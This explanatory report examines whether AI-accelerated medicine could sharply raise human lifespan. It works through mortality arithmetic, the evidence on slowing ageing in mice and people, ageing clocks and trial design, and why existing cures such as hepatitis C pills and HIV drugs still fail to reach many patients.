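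Curing several diseases together adds more years than the sum of the separate gains. In the table, curing cancer alone adds 2.3 years and curing circulatory disease alone adds 4.5, a total of 6.8. Curing both prevents half of all deaths and adds eight years, because fewer of the people saved from one disease die of the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 after rapid AI progress, a gain of 16 years. By the same arithmetic, that would require preventing three-quarters of deaths at every age. Doubling life expectancy, which Amodei suggested is possible, would require preventing about 99.9% of them if the remaining risk kept doubling every eight years. Curing diseases could not do that, because accidents alone cause more than 0.1% of deaths.

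### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

The result is very different if the risk of death stops rising with age. With a constant yearly hazard m, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the average remaining life is 1/m years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a developed country, which he puts at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. At a constant 0.07%, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). The average would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 years at 0.08%.

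In the American table, a 20-year-old has a 0.071% chance of dying within a year, which also works out at about 1,400 years if the risk stays constant. But the result depends heavily on the risk chosen. The 0.038% risk for women of 20 gives 2,600 years, and the 0.103% risk for men gives 970. The risk is lowest at age ten, and holding it at that level would give about 10,000 years.

Most people would die before reaching the average of 1,400 years. Half would die within about 990 years, and a few would live for many thousands.

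The next table, calculated from 2024 American death rates, compares a medicine that halves everyone's risk of dying with one that keeps each person's risk from rising above its present level.

| Age now | Average years left today | If the risk halved at every age | If the risk stopped rising now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 67 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 32 | 39 | 256 |
| 60 | 24 | 30 | 113 |
| 70 | 16 | 21 | 55 |
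| 80 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Halving the risk of death adds only a few years at any age because the risk soon doubles again as people get older. Stopping the risk from rising with age adds centuries for the young but only about 12 years for an 80-year-old, whose risk is already high. To gain more, old people would need a treatment that brought their risk back down, which is why Bostrom assumes rejuvenation.

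A treatment that only slowed the rise in the risk of death with age would still add many years of life. If the risk doubled every 16 years after the age of 50 instead of every eight, a 50-year-old would live about 17 years longer on average, according to the Gompertz formula. Halving the risk at every age after 50 would add about seven years.

Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains untreated and average remaining life rises only from 40 to 60 years. He calls his assumptions about life extension very modest, but gaining those 20 years would require preventing about 82% of deaths at every age.

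In the 1,400-year case, most of the remaining deaths would come from what kills young adults today, such as accidents, violence and suicide. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, because superintelligence could make many of these deaths rarer too.

But the calculation also assumes that people will stay as safe as they are in a rich country in peacetime for more than a thousand years. If a war or pandemic killed one person in ten once a century, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of death and cut the average lifespan to under 600 years. That is still far more than curing diseases one at a time could add.

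### Why gains in life expectancy have slowed

In 1990, when many scientists expected life expectancy to keep rising quickly, Olshansky wrote in *Science* that it was unlikely to pass 85. In October 2024 he and his colleagues published a test of that prediction in *Nature Aging*. They used death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the highest life expectancy (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), along with Hong Kong and the United States.

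Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) describes a study that tested whether life expectancy was still rising by about three years a decade, as it did in rich countries for most of the twentieth century. The study also estimated how many newborns would reach 100 and how far death rates would have to fall to add one more year of life expectancy. Under the Gompertz law, adding that year requires death rates about 8% lower at every age.

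Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, or about 2.2 years a decade. Scientific American reports that the gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, and that American life expectancy fell for a time. People in Hong Kong live the longest in the world, but the researchers expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born there in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States.

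Olshansky concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. He expects fewer than 15% of women and 5% of men in most countries to reach 100 (Associated Press, *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*).

American life expectancy has risen since his data end, but the rise is a poor measure of progress against disease. Life expectancy grew by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019, fell to 76.4 in 2021 during the pandemic and reached a record 79.0 in 2024, according to *The US life expectancy rebound*. Arias and colleagues found that fewer accidental deaths, a category that includes most drug overdoses, accounted for 45% of the improvements between 2023 and 2024. Fewer deaths from heart disease accounted for 9%, and fewer from cancer for 6.5%.

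### The case against a limit

The most detailed challenge so far is *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), which covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. It also finds that average gains have slowed. By 2018–2019 life expectancy was rising by 55 days a year for men and 35 for women, about half the pace of the 1990s.

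But gains slowed much less in the regions where people live longest. In the top tenth of regions, men's yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 90 days in the 1990s to 77 in the 2010s, and women's fell from 60 to 44. In the bottom tenth, men's fell from 129 days to 59 and women's from 94 to 39. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limit.

Bonnet and colleagues' strongest evidence against a biological limit is the age at which progress slowed. Among women aged 55 to 74, the chance of dying fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. Between 75 and 84, it kept falling by about 1.5% a year. If people were reaching a biological limit, progress should have stalled among the oldest first. Bonnet and colleagues blame much of the slowdown on smoking, alcohol, poor diet and lack of exercise, which governments can do something about.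 But their age groups stop at 84, so a limit that mainly affects people over 85 would not show up in these figures.

The comparison of top regions is weaker because the top group changed. When Bonnet and colleagues followed the regions that led in the 1990s, their gains in life expectancy slowed too. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for male life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019. Better health care may explain some of that rise, and so may well-off, healthy people moving there.

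History also gives reasons to doubt any proposed limit. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. In the 1960s many experts thought that life expectancy had almost stopped rising for good, because rich countries had already beaten most infectious diseases. It then kept rising as prevention and treatment of heart disease improved. But a more recent study of 23 rich countries, which followed people by year of birth, also found that gains are slowing.

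### What past trends can show about new medicine

Olshansky's study is good evidence about the kind of medicine practiced between 1990 and 2019, so it can be used to test Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. At 2.2 years a decade, that much progress would add about 11 to 22 years to life expectancy. At the European pace of 2018–2019, a full century of progress would add only 15 years for men and 10 for women. AI that only sped up today's medicine would therefore fall far short of doubling life expectancy.

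In his 2024 essay, Amodei argued that doubling life expectancy again would be "on trend", because it almost doubled in the twentieth century. Much of that increase came from preventing childhood deaths, a gain that a country can make only once. In the United States, 99% of newborns already live to 20.

William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, objects that the study cannot show what a treatment for ageing would do, because nobody used one between 1990 and 2019. He agrees in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that medicine did not slow ageing in those years, but points out that no health programme was trying to. He worries that the study will discourage research on rejuvenating cells and tissues.

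Olshansky agrees with Mair on the main point. He called the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, and he wants more money for research on the biology of ageing. In terms of the Gompertz law, medicine has so far mostly lowered a, the level of risk, and done little to reduce b, the rate at which risk rises with age. Only experiments could show that a drug reduces b. Unlike an ordinary cure, such a drug should reduce deaths from cancer, heart disease and dementia together.

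## Slowing or reversing ageing

Several drugs slow ageing in mice, and the best lengthen the animals' lives by about a quarter. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. The first human trial of the most ambitious approach, which tries to make old cells young again, began in April 2026 with an injection into one man's eye.

### Ageing as something to treat

Biologists use "ageing" to mean the gradual loss of function throughout the body that makes most serious diseases more likely with each year. They disagree about its causes. A well-known list of "hallmarks of ageing", first published in 2013, includes damaged DNA, worn-out cells and poor control of proteins. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) object in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that the list rests on expert opinion and that many of its entries may accompany ageing without causing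 it.

Scientists can change the speed of ageing without settling that argument. In 1935 researchers found that rodents live longer if they eat about 30% less than they would choose to. These animals also get tumours later, and their muscles, hearts and kidneys work for longer. In 1996 another team found that a mutation in a single gene made mice live over 40% longer. Treating one disease would not have such broad effects, so the results suggest that shared processes control how fast many parts of the body decline.

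### Drugs that lengthen life in mice

The best evidence on drugs comes from the US government's Interventions Testing Program, which tests each drug at three laboratories at once. The programme uses genetically varied mice, so that results don't depend on the quirks of one inbred strain, and it publishes its failures. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex, and nine of those worked only in males. Although experts choose the candidates, only about 15% succeed at the first dose tried.

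Rapamycin is the most effective single drug for extending lifespan in mice. It raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females, and it works about as well when started in middle age. It blocks mTOR, a protein that signals cells to grow when food is plentiful, so cells respond as if food were scarce and recycle more of their damaged parts.

Strong, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, gave mice rapamycin together with acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch. When treatment started at nine months, median lifespan rose by 28% in females and 34% in males. The gain in males ranged from 13% at one laboratory to 49% at another, where the untreated mice had died unusually young, so the average may be too high. When treatment started at 16 months, the gain was only 13%.

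About 80% of these mice die of cancer, so a drug could lengthen their lives just by preventing tumours, but rapamycin seems to do more. At 22 months, nine of ten kinds of age-related damage were less common in treated mice than in untreated mice, including damage to the heart, liver and tendons. Only five of the nine differences were statistically significant.

Doctors have long given rapamycin to kidney transplant patients to suppress their immune systems. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 healthy adults took low weekly doses of the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. Rapamycin did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, but women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial was too short to show whether the drug extends life.

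Trials in pet dogs may give an earlier answer than trials in people, because dogs age several times faster. Dogs also share their owners' homes and get many of the same diseases. A trial called TRIAD is comparing rapamycin with a placebo in dogs, with lifespan as its main measure, and is large enough to detect a 9% change.

### Clearing worn-out cells

Damaged cells sometimes stop dividing without dying. These senescent cells build up with age and release substances that inflame surrounding tissue, and drugs called senolytics aim to kill them. Much of the interest comes from experiments, described in *A Mechanism‐Based Framework for Anti‐Aging Strategies*, in which Baker and colleagues engineered mice so that these cells could be destroyed on demand. Destroying the cells lengthened the median lifespan of normal mice by about a quarter.

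Results in people are much weaker. The most tested treatment combines dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, with quercetin, a compound found in many plants. Fourteen patients with lung fibrosis moved better after taking it, but the study had no control group. *Senotherapy for chronic lung disease* reports that a later randomised trial in 12 patients found no improvement in symptoms or lung function, although three weeks of treatment was probably too short to produce one.

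The largest trial described in *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* involved 60 postmenopausal women. After 20 weeks, bone density had improved only in the women with the most senescent cells. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it could be due to chance.

The mouse programme also tested fisetin, another supposed senolytic. It did not lengthen the animals' lives or remove senescent cells from the three tissues examined. Austad and colleagues doubt there is a single type of senescent cell for a drug to target. If they are right, the engineered mice show that removing some of these cells helps, but researchers will need different drugs for different tissues.

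### Partial reprogramming

Nearly all of a person's cells contain the same genes, and chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes are active. These marks change with age. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Doing this fully inside a living body would be dangerous, because a heart cell that became a stem cell would stop beating and might form a tumour. Partial reprogramming switches the genes on briefly, or uses only three of them, to make the cell younger without losing its function.

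The best-known result in normal mice is a 109% increase in remaining life, which is a gain of about 7% over the whole lifespan, or some six human years. Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, treated male mice aged 124 weeks, roughly 77 in human years. The treated mice typically lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 for the others, and were less frail. Most of the team worked for Rejuvenate Bio, a company that develops gene therapies.

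It is unclear how long the effect lasts. The review *Age reprogramming* describes early laboratory work in which rejuvenated cells aged again within days. In a later experiment on mice with a premature ageing disease, a single two-and-a-half-week treatment still had benefits six months afterwards.

The first human trial uses ER-100, a gene therapy from Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded. The FDA cleared the trial in January 2026, Fortune reported. A virus carries three of Yamanaka's genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off (Scientific American, *World-first*). The first patient was a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026).

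Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration*, released in October, reports early results from three patients. None had serious side effects in 56 days, and two saw better, each improving noticeably on at least 28% of the points in a standard eye test. There was no control group, and scores on this test vary between visits and often improve with practice. The company is now tripling the dose.

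Cancer is the main fear. Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity company, told Scientific American that the eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to kill. Treating the whole body would be far harder. At the dose Cano Macip and colleagues gave their mice, a person weighing 70 kg would need about 20,000 times as much virus as the first ER-100 patients received. Doses a few times higher than that have killed patients in other gene therapy trials. Life Biosciences is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet, and its trial measures safety and eyesight, so even complete success would not show that ER-100 slows ageing.

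### How long a trial of ageing would take

A direct test would be to give a drug to older people and count the deaths. Suppose the volunteers are 70, with the average American's 1.8% risk of dying within a year at that age, and that this risk doubles every eight years without the drug. The table shows how many volunteers a ten-year trial would need to meet the standards of proof of an ordinary drug trial.

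| Risk of death after 70 | Share who die within ten years | Volunteers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 8 years (no drug) | 24.3% | – |
| Doubles every 10 years | 22.4% | 8,200 |
| Doubles every 16 years | 20.0% | 1,460 |
| Stops rising | 16.6% | 430 |

A trial with fewer than 900 people could show that a drug stopped ageing completely, but it would take up the whole decade in which Amodei expects most cures. To finish in five years, the trial would need about 5,000 people in each group. A drug that only slowed ageing a little would need a huge trial, and researchers would wait ten years to learn whether to try something else.

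### Ageing clocks

Researchers therefore want a biomarker, a measurement that shows within months whether a drug is slowing ageing. Amodei thinks this may be the most important thing missing, and that it must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Grey hair is a good sign of age, for example, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer.

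The leading candidates are ageing clocks, most of which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. The geneticist Steve Horvath's 2013 clock used 353 places on the genome and was usually right to within about four years. But a clock that estimated age perfectly would be useless to doctors, because it would give the same reading for a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one.

Newer ageing clocks are more useful because, among people of the same age, those with worse readings tend to die sooner. GrimAge was built to predict death. DunedinPACE estimates how fast someone is ageing, and was developed from two decades of health checks on about a thousand New Zealanders born in the same year.

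A treatment that lowers a person's reading on an ageing clock may still not lengthen their life. Heart-rhythm drugs used in the 1980s improved a measurement linked to survival but killed patients. No trial has yet shown that slowing people's ageing clocks makes them live longer.

The clocks also give different results. When volunteers ate less in a two-year trial, DunedinPACE slowed by 2% to 3%, while GrimAge did not change. *DNA Methylation Signatures of Cellular Senescence Are Not Reversed by Senolytic Treatment* drew partly on 19 people who took dasatinib and quercetin for six months. The drugs may have failed to clear the senescent cells, or the methylation marks may be a poor measure of them.

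The target and molecule of the lung drug rentosertib both came from AI. Six protein-based clocks indicated that patients in its trial had become biologically younger, according to *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026). But a scarred lung may release proteins that make a patient look older on these clocks. If so, treating the scarring would improve the reading without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. A trial in healthy people would help to show whether the drug slows ageing more broadly.

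Austad and colleagues compare a clock to a car's odometer, which has to be read twice to show how fast the car is going, and they want a measure that works like a speedometer. They found the same group of changes, such as more of certain protective proteins in the brain, in at least ten kinds of slow-ageing mice. If these changes reliably mark slow ageing, researchers could test a drug in about a quarter of the time and at a twentieth of the cost of a lifespan study. However, most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, and few of the changes can be measured in blood.

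Machine learning might find better signs that a treatment extends life. In a study that Austad and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on blood from mice given four life-extending treatments, then tested it on a fifth. They repeated this with each of the five treatments held out in turn, and in males the model correctly predicted longer life every time. It also predicted longer life for females on two drugs that don't lengthen females' lives. Austad and colleagues take this as a sign that the sexes share some of the changes, but for choosing drugs these predictions are false positives.

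More capable AI would face the same shortage of examples, because no drug is known to slow ageing in people. Old trials could partly fill the gap. Some drugs, such as statins, are known to reduce deaths, and where researchers kept participants' blood they could check whether each clock slowed in the people who benefited. Researchers could also measure strength, memory and immunity directly. XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million contest launched in 2023, asks teams to reverse at least ten years of decline in all three in older people within a year of treatment. Such measures are harder to game because stronger muscles, for example, are worth having even if they don't lengthen life.

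### The case for a lifespan of 150

Amodei gives three reasons to think that lifespan could double to about 150. One is the near-doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century, which came mostly from fewer children dying. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a textbook chapter by the biologist Uri Alon, reports that median lifespan rose by 50 years over two centuries while the upper limit stayed near 120. Jeanne Calment of France died at 122 in 1997, and nobody has reached 120 since. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing differs from curing disease, but argues that smooth trends often come from a series of very different advances. His argument is a reason to expect some continued progress, but it gives little evidence about treating ageing, which contributed almost nothing to the earlier gains.

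He also points to drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The most carefully tested combination in mice fell just short of that range, adding 21% in females and 24% in males to the age by which nine in ten had died. Even a 50% gain would raise American life expectancy only from 79 to about 119.

People would probably gain less than mice. Underfed monkeys lived longer in one long study but not in another. Some people inherit an inability to respond to growth hormone, which resembles one of the mutations that make mice live much longer. They rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they do not live noticeably longer than their relatives. A treatment that copied the 1996 dwarf-mouse mutation might also come too late for adults, because six weeks of growth hormone early in life cancelled the mutation's whole benefit in those mice.

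The third reason is that some turtles live 200 years, so human lifespans are not at a theoretical limit. Bowhead whales, which can live for over 200 years, are a better example because they are mammals. They show that a large body can last that long. But their long lives depend on many genes working together from birth, and reproducing this in an adult would take more changes than one drug can make. Optimists reply that biologists could copy only the most useful traits. In 2025 researchers reported that bowhead cells repair broken DNA unusually well, partly because they make a lot of one protein.

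Amodei admits that it would be hard to know within ten years whether lifespan had doubled. Someone aged 50 in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2135. Falling death rates among treated people would give an earlier sign, as in the table above, but would not show how long the effect lasts.

### Escape velocity

Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 might give people enough time to reach longevity escape velocity, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want. He adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible.

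A tenfold speed-up in medicine might reach the required pace for a while. Ten times western Europe's recent gains in life expectancy would be 350 to 550 days a year. But those are gains for newborns, and older people gain less. The pace would also have to continue after the easiest discoveries were made. If medicine worked only by lowering death rates, it would have to cut them by about 8% every year, to about 1% of today's after 50 years.

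Aubrey de Grey, the British researcher who popularised the idea, offers a way around this in his 2004 paper *Escape Velocity*. He expects drugs that merely slow ageing to do little for people, because hunger extends life proportionally less in long-lived species than in short-lived ones. He proposes repairing the damage instead, and sorts it into seven kinds, including lost cells, senescent cells and waste that builds up inside and around cells. Doctors could remove damage without fully understanding what causes it, just as a mechanic can keep an old car running without redesigning the engine. The first repairs need not be perfect, because if they gave a 60-year-old another twenty years, better versions could arrive before the damage built up again.

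In 2005, 28 scientists replied that none of de Grey's proposed treatments had lengthened the life of any animal. Clearing senescent cells has since done so in mice, which counts in his favour, but it has shown little benefit in people so far. Removing the waste protein linked to Alzheimer's only modestly slows the disease. All seven repairs would have to work, because any kind of damage that remained would eventually kill the patient. De Grey's Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation wants to test combinations of treatments in middle-aged mice, according to Wood, its executive director. A large gain in those mice would be much better evidence than any trend in human life expectancy.

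### Whether regulators could approve a drug for ageing

American law does not forbid approving a drug for ageing, because its definition of a drug includes products meant to affect how the body works as well as those meant to treat disease. The harder part is proving a benefit that the FDA will accept. The FDA has never approved a drug for ageing as such.

The most developed plan is a trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). It would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for around six years. The researchers would count how many stayed free of several common diseases of old age. Austad and colleagues report that the FDA accepted this approach in discussions. After nearly a decade of campaigning, the trial has not started because nobody will pay the roughly $50 million it would cost. Metformin is off patent and sells for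 little more than aspirin, so no company would earn the money back.

Metformin may also be the wrong drug. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* found that it raised the median lifespan of male mice by 7%, which could be chance, and did not extend the lifespan of females. Austad and colleagues think scientists choosing today might prefer a newer type of diabetes drug. Even a failed trial would show companies with better drugs how to get them approved. Austad and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra year of healthy life for Americans would be worth up to $38 trillion. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, $50 million of public money would be small by comparison.

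Vets may have drugs that slow ageing before doctors do. In 2023 the FDA's animal medicine centre agreed that a drug from the company Loyal had a reasonable chance of lengthening the lives of large dogs, one step towards conditional approval.

The FDA could in principle grant accelerated approval to a human drug because it slowed an ageing clock, but only if the clock were reasonably likely to predict a benefit. No clock has met that standard. Demand for rapamycin is already growing among people who get it from willing doctors or buy it illegally, but without a control group, their experience will not establish whether it works.

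## Who would get the treatments

For more than ten years, doctors have been able to cure hepatitis C with a short course of pills, but the disease still kills about 240,000 people a year. Any cure that AI helped find would depend on the same clinics, budgets and laws to reach patients.

### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a virus that spreads through blood and slowly damages the liver, often for decades before the patient feels ill. The first drugs to attack the virus directly went on sale in 2013. Smith (2026) writes in *Why do we still let hepatitis C kill thousands every year?* that today's versions cure more than 95% of patients in eight to twelve weeks, with few or no side effects.

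According to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*, 47 million people were living with hepatitis C in 2024. Only 20% of the people eligible for treatment since 2015 had received it. Between 2015 and 2024, deaths fell by 12% and new infections by 8%, far short of the 80% cut in infections that governments had promised by 2030.

Eleven million people knew they had the virus but were not on treatment. Nearly all of the other 36 million must have been undiagnosed, so the price of the pills was not yet keeping them from treatment.

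Hepatitis B has had an effective vaccine for decades, yet deaths from it rose by 17% between 2015 and 2024, to 1.1 million. The vaccine cannot help people who already have a chronic infection, and fewer than 5% of them take the drugs that control it. In WHO's African region, only 17% of newborns get the first dose.

Some countries have done much better. Egypt, which once had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, tested about 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019. Egyptian companies made the pills cheaply, and finding and curing each patient cost about $130. Egypt's experience supports the view of specialists in IDSA Reporter's *Hepatitis C elimination a 'political commitment challenge'* (2026), who blame a lack of political will more than a lack of science.

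### HIV treatment and smallpox

Treatment for HIV has spread much further, although patients must take it for life. When effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, they cost over $10,000 a year, and almost nobody in Africa could get them. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year, and members of the World Trade Organization agreed that countries could override patents to protect public health. The Global Fund, an international financing body, and PEPFAR, an American aid programme, then paid for drugs and clinics. In many countries nurses and community workers took over tasks that doctors did elsewhere.

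UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) reports that the share of people with HIV on treatment rose from 24% in 2010 to 78% in 2025, when 32.1 million people were taking the drugs. Deaths fell by 57% over the same period, to 570,000. Winnie Byanyima, who heads UNAIDS, credits the treatment with saving more than 28.5 million lives, according to allAfrica's *Science is Not the Problem*.

These gains depend on continued funding. International money for HIV fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Governments mostly kept patients on treatment, but in 62 countries with early data, the number of people taking preventive HIV drugs fell 38%.

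Smallpox shows that an effective vaccine can exist long before a campaign delivers it widely. The vaccine dates from 1796, yet the disease was still killing people in the 1960s. *The Disappointment of Smallpox Eradication and Economic Development* describes an American programme in 19 West and Central African countries, part of a worldwide effort that WHO supervised. WHO stepped up that effort in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. A freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat made the work easier.

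### How many deaths existing medicine could prevent

Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, estimated how many people die because they lack good care. For 61 conditions that doctors can treat without advanced technology, they compared death rates among patients in 137 poorer countries with those in 23 rich countries that have strong health systems. They removed deaths that public health measures could have prevented, then split the rest by whether the person had used health services.

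For rich countries, OECD's *Avoidable mortality* counts deaths before age 75 that better prevention or care could have avoided. The breakdown below of the OECD total is calculated from the OECD's average death rates.

| Deaths a year that could be avoided through | 137 poorer countries, 2016 | 36 OECD countries, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 8.6 million | about 1 million |
| Prevention, such as less smoking and safer roads | 7.0 million | about 2 million |
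| Total | 15.6 million | over 3 million |

Existing health care could therefore prevent roughly 9.6 million deaths a year, or about one in six worldwide. Including prevention raises the share to almost one in three. These figures are rough because the two studies cover different years and both include a few of the same countries, such as Mexico.

These patients need better delivery of today's medicine rather than new drugs. Better delivery would help much less with most of the other deaths, which are largely from diseases of old age, so Amodei's case for discovery still holds for those.

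The good a new cure did would also depend on how many patients received it. If AI found a pill that cured 95% of all cancers, which kill about 30,000 people a day, it would prevent about 5,700 deaths a day if it reached 20% of patients, as the hepatitis C pills have. It would prevent about 22,000 if it reached 78%, as HIV treatment has. A cancer cure would probably spread faster than the hepatitis C pills did, because cancer eventually makes people ill enough to seek help.

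### Why treatments don't reach people

Patients have to get through several steps to benefit from a treatment, and some are lost at each one. In 2025, 88% of people with HIV knew they had it, 89% of those were on treatment, and the drugs controlled the virus in 95% of those on treatment. Multiplying these rates (0.88 × 0.89 × 0.95) gives 0.74, so about a quarter of people with HIV did not have the virus under control through treatment.

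Diagnosis is a large obstacle for diseases without early symptoms, because someone has to test people who feel well. It also limits who can get newer cancer drugs, which often work only against tumours with a particular mutation. *In New Orleans, Oncology Experts Say New Therapies Are Outpacing Access* (Caffrey, 2026) reports on a discussion of blood tests that show when a breast tumour has mutated and the patient should change drugs. Melanie Sheen, an oncologist, said that insurers don't always cover the test as generously as the drug, and that FDA approval doesn't guarantee coverage of either.

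Patents keep prices high by giving a company a monopoly, usually for 20 years from the application date. Gilead launched its main hepatitis C pill in the United States at $84,000 a course, while generic makers elsewhere later sold courses for under $100. Companies argue that monopoly profits pay for the many drugs that fail. That argument would weaken if AI made drugs cheaper to discover and more likely to work, although companies would still have to pay for trials.

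Gilead also makes lenacapavir, an injection that gives almost complete protection against HIV for six months. It costs about $28,000 a year in the United States, but generic makers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027. Gilead's licence does not cover Brazil, which hosted some of the trials and is considering overriding the patent. Funders hope to reach 3 million people by 2028. UNAIDS says that only a few thousand people now get the injection, and that 20 million need preventive HIV drugs of some kind.

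Even free treatment does little good if staff lack the skills to provide it. Of the 8.6 million deaths Kruk and colleagues counted, they attributed 5.0 million to poor care and 3.6 million to people not using care. They describe an Indian programme that paid more than 50 million women to give birth in clinics. Survival did not improve for mothers or babies, and many of the clinics had no staff who could handle complications.

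AI might help most with this problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a program that checks clinicians' decisions in a study of about 40,000 visits. Clinicians who used it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, but there was no clear difference in how their patients fared.

Limited manufacturing can restrict access to a new product even when money is available. India banned most exports of COVID-19 vaccines in the spring of 2021, which cut off the main supplier to the international scheme for poorer countries. By the end of that year, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries.

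Some people also avoid care that is available. Four in ten patients with chronic conditions do not trust their health system, according to WHO's *Quality health services* (2025). Gulf News' *Why viral hepatitis remains a major global health challenge* reports that WHO's director-general blames stigma for keeping some people away from hepatitis care. Fear of arrest also keeps some people away from HIV services, since 66 countries still ban same-sex relations.

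The newest therapies face several of these problems at once. Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR medicine, can stop the attacks of severe pain caused by sickle cell disease, but it costs $2.2 million in the United States. Doctors have to collect the patient's stem cells, send them away for editing, and give strong chemotherapy before returning them, which means weeks in hospital. By late 2025, nearly two years after approval, only a few dozen patients had received it outside trials. Most of the roughly 8 million people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could provide the treatment, whatever its price.

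### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

Amodei argues in his 2024 essay that medicines spread better than most technologies. Developing a drug takes too long, he writes, but people generally use it once it exists. He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He hopes poorer countries will by then be healthier than rich countries are today.

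His two main reasons are that AI could plan vaccination campaigns and supply chains better than people do, and that new science could produce treatments that are easier to deliver. Malaria causes 17% of deaths between the ages of one month and five years, according to EMJ GOLD's *Progress on child mortality slows, UN report finds*. Today's malaria vaccines take four doses, so a single-dose vaccine would save three visits. Scientists are also working on a one-injection treatment for hepatitis C.

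Amodei also suggests gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. A few releases could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, without anyone treating millions of people. But a government has to allow the release. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military rulers shut down Target Malaria, a research project that had released modified mosquitoes as an early step towards gene drives.

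Amodei's timetable is much faster than that of the HIV programme, one of the best-funded health efforts in history. HIV treatment reached 47% of patients in 2015, 19 years after effective drug combinations arrived. Amodei is less confident about economies than about science, and names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles. He also worries that the people who most need help with decisions may refuse the technology, although he expects most refusals to fade.

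Within rich countries, he expects markets to make treatments cheap, as they did with mobile phones. But phone makers competed from early on, whereas a patent keeps competitors from selling the same drug for years. The economist Easterlin (1999) concluded from the history of life expectancy that free markets and economic growth would not have produced its rise without public policy. HIV treatment fits Easterlin's conclusion, because generic competition lowered the price and public money bought the drugs.

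### Proposals for sharing the benefits

AI companies have promised money more often than medicines. In 2026 Anthropic, Amodei's company, published an economic framework meant to prepare workers for AI and ensure its financial benefits are "broadly shared". Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. That sum equals about 16 months of HIV spending in poorer countries at the 2024 level, and part of it will go to research.

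One project does pay for delivery. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

Other proposals would change who can afford a drug. Bhalotra and Pogge (2012), in *Ethical and Economic Perspectives on Global Health Interventions*, wanted new international rules for developing, pricing and distributing medicines. Pogge has also proposed a Health Impact Fund, which would pay companies that sold their drugs at cost, according to how much the drugs improved health. A company would earn more by curing more people, including poor people. The difficulty is measuring each drug's effect accurately enough to set the payment.

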